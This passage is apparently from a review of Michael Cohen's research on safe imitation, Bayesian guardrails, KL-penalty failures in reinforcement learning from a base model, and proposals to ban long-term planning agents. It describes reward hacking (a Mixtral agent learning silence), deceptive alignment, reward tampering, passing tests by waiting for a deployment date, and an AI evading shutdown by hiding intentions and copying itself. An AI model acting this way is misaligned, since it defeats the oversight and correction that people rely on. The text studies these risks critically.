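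Let $\theta_t$ be the probability of asking for help at step t, |A| the number of actions, and w the prior weight of the true demonstrator model. The bound on queries is

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\theta_t^3 \ \le\ s, \qquad s = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

This allows infinitely many queries but makes them ever rarer. The true model stays among the leading ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. Now consider a bad event that would have probability p over t steps if the demonstrator made every choice. The probability that it happens under the imitator, while the true model stays among the leading ones, is at most

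$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\frac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\log\log\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}$$

This bound goes to zero as p does, though very slowly. It requires that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it.

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator by having it imitate a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million possible models of the travel agent, and a client quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. The task was easier than its length might suggest because most steps needed no recommendation.

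The formulas give far weaker guarantees than this. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, as in the experiment, and equal prior weights, the true model is almost certain to stay among the leading ones. But s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, and the bound on bad events stays above 1 unless p is smaller than about e to the power −6 × 10¹⁹. The theorems show that safe imitation is possible in principle, and the practical evidence comes from a very small simulation. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on α is poor, though it may be possible to improve it. They also say that the true demonstrator will often not be among the models and that they have no general guidance on choosing α.

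The design has one safeguard that doesn't depend on these numbers. Suppose a leading model predicts the demonstrator perfectly for years and then predicts a disastrous action. If the true model is also among the leading ones and gives that action a probability of zero, the imitator cannot take it without asking. A forum post about the result is titled *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which refers to the problem of trained systems acquiring goals their designers did not intend. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) later built on the imitator in a proposal for language models.

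### Whether ordinary imitation is safe

Most imitation learners do not ask for help. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even these learners would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that gained such control and accepted extinction would therefore be imitating humans very badly, which an advanced imitator should not do.

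The fact that nobody has ever taken total control supports the argument less than it seems to, because people have never had the chance to show what they would do with the necessary power. The argument is stronger if the imitator copies human limitations as well as human motives, though many fast copies of it could still have abilities that no individual human has.

Cohen and Hutter reject six arguments for danger. Four of them have fairly short answers:

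- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2008 that a good predictor needs a part that decides where to direct its attention, and that this part might seize resources to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever seen its choices affect a computation, so the simplest model of its actions leaves out any effect on the outside world.
- David Krueger, an AI researcher, argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that an imitator of human decisions would probably learn a planning process of its own. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, the danger is that optimal planning is simpler to describe than human planning. They answer that the data easily distinguish the two, since no human plans by first taking over the world.
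- The writer Gwern Branwen imagined in 2022 an imitator of text that comes to believe it is continuing a story about a superintelligence. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author cannot write a plan that would actually work.
- Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that anything able to simulate human planning contains the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that calculating a plan inside a simulation does not carry it out.

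Paul Christiano's argument from hostile hypotheses, which Cohen and Hutter call the Cartesian Demon Argument, is harder to answer. As in Wei Dai's objection to BoMAI, a predictor might rely on a short program that simulates a universe containing intelligent beings. These beings guess that someone is using a simulation of them to make predictions. They reproduce human behaviour accurately until a well-chosen moment, then output an action that serves their own interests. Christiano thinks it is possible, but unlikely, that the argument is correct for real systems.

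Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to choose which world to imitate, presumably by sampling from a range of important worlds that they could exploit. A rival explanation could sample from the same range directly, without the beings, and they think this would be much simpler. If it were not, they add, people should believe that a demon is feeding them their observations. The disagreement is about whether a program that describes "important and exploitable worlds" directly would be shorter than one that describes a universe whose inhabitants work out the idea for themselves. The answer is not obvious, and nobody knows how to calculate either length. The simpler rival also needs to fit the data as well as the hostile hypothesis does.

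In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment, the possibility that a trained network contains a subagent with its own goal. The subagent behaves well during training to avoid being changed, then pursues its goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples concern reinforcement learning, and they give two reasons to doubt that the same would happen in imitation learning. First, the subagent would need to believe that its world lasts beyond the next update to the network's parameters, although its task doesn't require that belief. Second, the network must also contain a part that predicts human behaviour, and during training the subagent only approves that part's output. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should put the subagent's parameters to better use.

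Cohen and Hutter concede that the second reason is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on the network's architecture, and a network may use the same parameters for both jobs. The first reason also seems inconclusive. A network that imitates people who write about AI has to learn how training and deployment work, although Cohen and Hutter are right that this differs from applying the knowledge to itself.

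A pure imitator may also not be capable enough to matter. A person working on a project for months keeps learning from it, and a system that does the same needs some process that keeps changing its parameters. If that process is reinforcement learning, the argument that imitation is safe no longer applies to the system.

### Estimating the worst plausible harm

Caution about leading hypotheses can also be used to check another agent's actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the hypotheses to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the majority may overrule the correct member. The committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as the correct member's, but relying on it would block nearly every action if the committee included every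 implausible theory.

When the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the true theory eventually dominates the posterior. A guardrail can then pick the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. From some point on, which the result doesn't specify, the chosen theory's predicted probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability. A theory that predicts a lower probability could have a higher product only if it had more posterior weight than the true theory, which the true theory's dominance rules out.

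An agent's actions usually change what it sees next, so its observations are not independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues select leading theories by the same rule as the imitator. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the leading theories' highest estimate of the probability of harm is never below the true probability. For example, with a prior weight of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.0005.

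The problem of the box and the camera arises again here. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the system records it. If α is small enough, both are likely to stay among the leading theories as long as the recording works, so the guardrail can reject a first attempt at tampering if tampering is harmful under the true theory.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game with ten possible actions and 1,024 possible settings of a hidden reward rule. An agent played for up to 25 steps and learned the rule from its rewards, but a reward above a threshold caused an explosion. Each guardrail blocked any action whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeded a chosen limit. For comparison, one guardrail used the ordinary average over all theories, and another was given the true theory.

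Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with a very small α allowed few explosions but blocked almost every action, so the agent earned little reward. With a large α, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50 per cent chance of causing one. With intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as the ordinary average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The test therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious guardrail at settings where the agent can still do much. Even correct risk estimates would not prevent frequent explosions if the limit were too loose, because an agent that took a 10 per cent risk at every step would cause an explosion in 93 per cent of 25-step games.

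Bengio and colleagues suggest that demonstrations by a mentor could reduce the excess caution. They also propose training neural networks to estimate the posteriors, because calculating them exactly would take too much computation outside small games. The estimates would contain errors that the proofs do not cover, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit them.

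## From the theory to language models and to regulation

Companies usually build a chatbot by training a base model to predict text that people wrote, then using reinforcement learning to make its answers score well with human raters or a program that stands in for them. Because the scores are imperfect, a model that pursued them without limit could produce strange text that scores well. Developers therefore add a penalty for straying from the base model, hoping that a model that stays close to an imitation of people will behave roughly as people do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, first released in 2024, Cohen and colleagues argue that this penalty will stop working as agents and base models improve.

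### Close to the imitation, far from the person

The penalty is the KL divergence from the base model. For an agent π and a base model β it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_{1:m})}{\beta(a_{1:m})}\right]$$

where $a_{1:m}$ is the agent's whole run of actions, and the average is over what the agent itself does. If the agent always does something that the base model would do once in 1,000 times, it pays log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, and a bit is about 0.69 nats.) If the base model would never do it, the price is infinite. A developer who could measure the penalty from a trustworthy person would therefore have a real guarantee, because the agent could never do what that person would never do.

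Developers have only an imitation of the person. Suppose the person never presses a certain button, the imitation presses it 1 per cent of the time, and the agent copies the imitation exactly. The agent's divergence from the imitation is zero and the person's is about 0.01 nats, but the agent's divergence from the person is infinite. Training a model to predict people reduces only the person's divergence from the model. It heavily penalizes the model for ruling out something that people then do, but barely penalizes it for leaving a little probability on things they never do.

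### A cheap switch to reward-seeking

A good imitator would assign very little probability to such actions in familiar situations. The main theorem concerns unfamiliar situations, and its base model is an ideal imitator that applies AIXI's prior to programs that predict the person's actions.

If an event E has never happened, then for every program that predicts the person, there is a longer one that makes the same predictions until E happens and then searches for plans with near-maximal reward. The extra code has to recognise E, calculate the reward, run the search and specify how much reward is enough. If this takes Δ bits, the longer program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Because the two programs make identical predictions until E happens, no earlier evidence can change the ratio of their weights. The safety theorem for the pessimistic agent also relies on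 a hypothesis that nobody can refute, but that hypothesis makes the agent cautious instead of letting it pursue near-maximal reward.

When E happens, the imitator must therefore assign a probability of at least 2^−Δ to a switch to reward-seeking. It then assigns any sequence of reward-seeking actions, however long, at least 2^−Δ times the probability that a true reward-seeker would. So the agent can seek reward for the rest of its life while diverging from the imitator by at most Δ bits in total.

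If the switch takes 40 extra bits to program, the imitator may assign it a probability of only about one in a trillion, but the agent can still make it while adding at most 40 bits, or 27.7 nats, to its KL divergence from the imitator. Nearly all of this divergence accrues at the start. Suppose the original programs give each reward-seeking action a probability of one half. Each such action then doubles the relative weight of the altered programs, and after about 40 actions the two groups have equal weight. From then on, the imitator assigns increasing probability to further reward-seeking, so continuing adds almost nothing to the divergence. Over a million actions, the average is 0.00004 bits per action. If a developer allowed an average of 0.01 nats per action, the total allowance would be enough for the switch within 2,800 actions.

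The agent can imitate the base model without using any of its budget until a suitable event occurs, and use the budget then. More training data hardly helps. Some simple events will already have occurred in the data, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching the billionth step, for example, is a suitable event because it takes few bits to describe and has never happened before.

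Using another measure of distance would not necessarily help either. Cohen and colleagues prove that if developers limit total variation distance, a common alternative, only actions that maximize expected reward become more likely, even if the base model is a perfect copy of the person.

The theorem shows that there is a reward-seeking policy that needs only a small budget, and that an agent making the best use of a large enough budget would earn at least as much reward as that policy. The conclusion that this would be catastrophic also depends on the 2022 argument that the surest way to get near-maximal reward is to take control of the reward. Cohen and colleagues do not estimate Δ for a realistic agent. No real network considers every program, but they cite a suggestion by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference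 for short programs. If he is right, the problem should grow as predictors consider a wider range of possibilities and weigh them more carefully, but the theorem does not show when, or at what model size, it would become serious.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model then close to the state of the art. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral base model wrote the student's. Another model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, or word fragments.

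The same base model served as the reference for the KL penalty. Developers usually apply a fixed penalty rate per token, but Cohen and colleagues found this hard to tune, so they instead gave the agent a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Short turns also left room for more replies, each with its own reward. The agents allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral even removed the blank lines between turns to fit in more replies. As in the proof, most of the divergence occurred in the first few turns, after which Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to continued silence. The agents allowed 10 nats could not fully establish this pattern, but used almost all of their allowed divergence on it.

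When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations without changing the budget, the share of empty turns stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, even though the average penalty per token had halved. A low penalty per token is therefore poor evidence that a model still behaves like its base model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the unmodified teacher to the 20-nat agent in 88.7 per cent of comparisons, and to the 10-nat agent in 84.7 per cent.

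A behaviour that an agent always shows on a budget of 10 nats must have a probability of at least 1 in 22,026 under the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly gives a student no reply. They infer that the agent's behaviour differs more from people's than from the base model's. This inference rests on a guess about the data, and web text may well contain many broken transcripts with empty turns. The sample is also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little.

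The experiment does not test the claim that near-maximal reward-seeking is simple to describe. Silence is simple and probably earns the most reward in this game, but it would be just as simple if it earned nothing. Mixtral was also far too weak to plan how to take control of its reward. The result is therefore evidence that reinforcement learning can find switches to simple, unhelpful behaviour that incur only a small KL penalty, but the claim that it would go on to search for reward in general remains theoretical.

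The proposed remedy is to use Cohen's help-seeking imitator as the base model. If its α is small enough, this imitator almost certainly never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so an agent diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the person. The penalty for anything the person would never do is then infinite again. However, the agent must sometimes decline to act and ask for help, and staying close to human behaviour may limit how far it can surpass people.

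Nobody has a practical version of this imitator. An ensemble of networks might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend using one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis.

### The case for a ban

Without a practical design of this kind, one option is not to build very capable planners at all. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) records that Cohen had already argued for this in January 2023 when, as a doctoral student, he gave evidence to British MPs alongside Osborne. He told them that superhuman AI "could kill everyone", and compared training an AI with training animals. He said that a dog that works for treats will help itself once it finds the treat cupboard, and that a bear in the woods would probably take the whole bag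 of treats by force.

He called AI "the wrong concept" for regulation and proposed targeting only artificial agents that plan over the long term using a learned model of the world. Regulators would judge the design of the algorithm that produces a network, because the network itself is too hard to inspect. When Stephen Metcalfe, one of the MPs, suggested pulling the plug, Cohen answered that a much smarter system would avoid raising suspicion while people could still shut it down, and might first copy itself to another machine. Metcalfe thought the scenario unrealistic.

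Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield turned the idea into a policy proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long period. Reinforcement learners with long horizons are the main example.

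The focus on long horizons comes from the 2022 argument, which does not cover short-sighted agents. BoMAI's benignity theorem also supports this focus. But the proposed class includes agents that do not maximize reward. The camera argument extends to any agent that learns about its goal through a channel it can tamper with. The case for including agents whose goals are written directly into their code depends on a looser argument. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy, speaking of reward maximizers, that truly maximizing over the long term requires removing potential threats. He accepts that some long-term planners would be harmless or even "magnificent", but says that nobody knows how to make one.

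Cohen thinks tests can't settle whether an agent is safe. If a test gives a dangerous agent a real opportunity to escape, the agent may escape. A simulated opportunity works only until an agent recognises it, after which an agent that wants to be deployed has good reason to behave well. Cohen warned that researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that such tricks work on the best agents of the day, and that the results would still be irrelevant to an agent that recognised the tricks.

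This conclusion follows from the assumption that the agent plans rationally and the judgment that advanced agents will recognise tests. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) points out that an agent could pass even without recognising the test, by behaving harmlessly until a date by which people will have deployed it. Such a date is also the kind of simple, unprecedented event on which the KL theorem depends.

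The proposal would therefore forbid developers to build long-term planning agents above some level of capability until there is a valid way to show that they are safe. A mathematical proof might one day do this, but no existing proof does. Even the pessimistic agent, a long-term planner with a safety theorem, is impractical to run. The ban reflects a judgment that developers should bear the burden of proof. Cohen told the MPs that people should prepare for superhuman AI to come early, because it might, which would leave them no more time to prepare.

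To enforce the ban, Cohen and colleagues propose mandatory reporting and controls on production. In the podcast interview, Cohen explained that regulators would list the capabilities that could let an agent escape human control and estimate the resources and training needed to produce them. Developers could not then run planning algorithms with enough computing power to make such an agent possible. He suggested the number of operations used in training as a crude measure, with a threshold between "10 to the 20 something" and 10 to the 30 something, a range that spans roughly a factor of ten billion. The theorems cannot narrow this range because they don't account for how much computation an agent needs.

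Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he argues informally that imitation is safe. The KL theorem shows why the exemption should not extend to an imitator that developers later train for reward, even if they keep it close to its base model.

### Objections to the ban

A ban needs a definition that separates dangerous planners from useful software, and Cohen concedes that his would also prohibit some harmless systems. He told the Center for AI Policy that he was not optimistic about drawing a very tight boundary, but that waiting for one would be too dangerous. Many companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so in practice the definition would have to rely mainly on its capability threshold to tell dangerous systems from harmless ones.

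CFG, a European think tank, has already changed the definition of long-term planning agents. In its recommendations for the AI summit in South Korea, it called for a ban on these agents "until proven safe" and described them as systems "capable of" devising and executing complex strategies. Cohen and his co-authors instead define them by what the algorithm is designed to do. A general-purpose chatbot could meet CFG's description even if nobody designed it to pursue a long-term goal.

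The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, illustrates a risk of definitions based on capabilities. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason in November 2026, objected that the bill would ban systems already in use, since its sponsors themselves say today's models can automate such research. The *Science* proposal at least starts from an algorithm's purpose, but any official list of dangerous capabilities would invite the same dispute.

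A threshold based on training computation could also miss dangerous systems. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* argues that some agents get most of their ability from computation they perform while running, and proposes regulating agents by how far they operate without human involvement. An opinion article in Common Dreams urged Congress to add limits on what agents may do in the world to the Sanders–Casar bill. Such limits seem useful for current agents and easier to enforce than a ban on intelligence. They would be weak protection against an agent that could escape control, the case Cohen has in mind.

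Enforcement abroad is harder still. When the MP Aaron Bell asked why other countries would comply, Cohen asked him to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that actually kills everyone. If every government understood what the button did, he said, none would race to reach it. Osborne added that countries had managed for decades to regulate nuclear weapons. The button example assumes that governments already agree about the danger, but a treaty would have to produce that agreement. A government that thought the button had a 90 per cent chance of bringing dominance might still race for it, especially if it expected a rival to do so. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that the United States could either restrict other countries' access to the necessary resources or sign treaties with them and verify compliance.

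The ban would also give up some economic value. Cohen told the MPs that safer algorithms would still offer "extraordinary economic value", because good imitations of people could do much of the economy's work far more cheaply. In the podcast interview, he acknowledged that an imitator might need more cognitive ability than any human to predict human writing accurately, and that retraining it towards another objective might unlock that ability. This gives companies a strong commercial reason to do what the ban would forbid. How much value the ban would give up depends on how much useful work imitation can do by itself, which Cohen's theorems do not address.

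### Agents and laws in late 2026

In January 2023 Cohen told the MPs that such dangerous AI had a small chance of arriving within five years and might take another 60. Agents have since become much more capable. According to Reason, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

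The estimate covers skill, not how far ahead an agent plans or what it is trying to achieve. But developers who train agents on long tasks often reward results that come only after many steps, which moves the agents closer to the class that Cohen wants to restrict. It has also become harder to dismiss the proposal by arguing that capable long-term planners are far off.

The law has not moved nearly as far. In September 2024 Cohen defended SB 1047, a California bill on AI systems that could cause mass casualties or half a billion dollars in damage, although he said the bill was not really about loss of control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it later that month. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Cohen had suggested similar transparency as an interim step, along with export controls on hardware. Congress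 has not passed the Sanders–Casar bill. Casar said in November 2026 that a "skinny bill" against AI that repeatedly improves itself should be a priority for the new Congress.

Cohen has continued to look for agents to which the 2022 argument does not apply, "with some success" according to his LawZero profile. In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen released a paper that continues this work on safer agents.

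In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a non-agentic alternative called "Scientist AI". It would form hypotheses about the world and use them to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions, but it would have no goals of its own. In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his recent research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case for such a predictor in July.

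A pure predictor would fall outside a ban on long-term planning agents, but it might not remain just a predictor once people use it. A strong predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself and about how people respond to its answers. Anyone could also repeatedly ask it which action would best serve some distant goal and have a program carry out the answers. The predictor and the program together would be a long-term planning agent, so regulators would have to examine the whole system.
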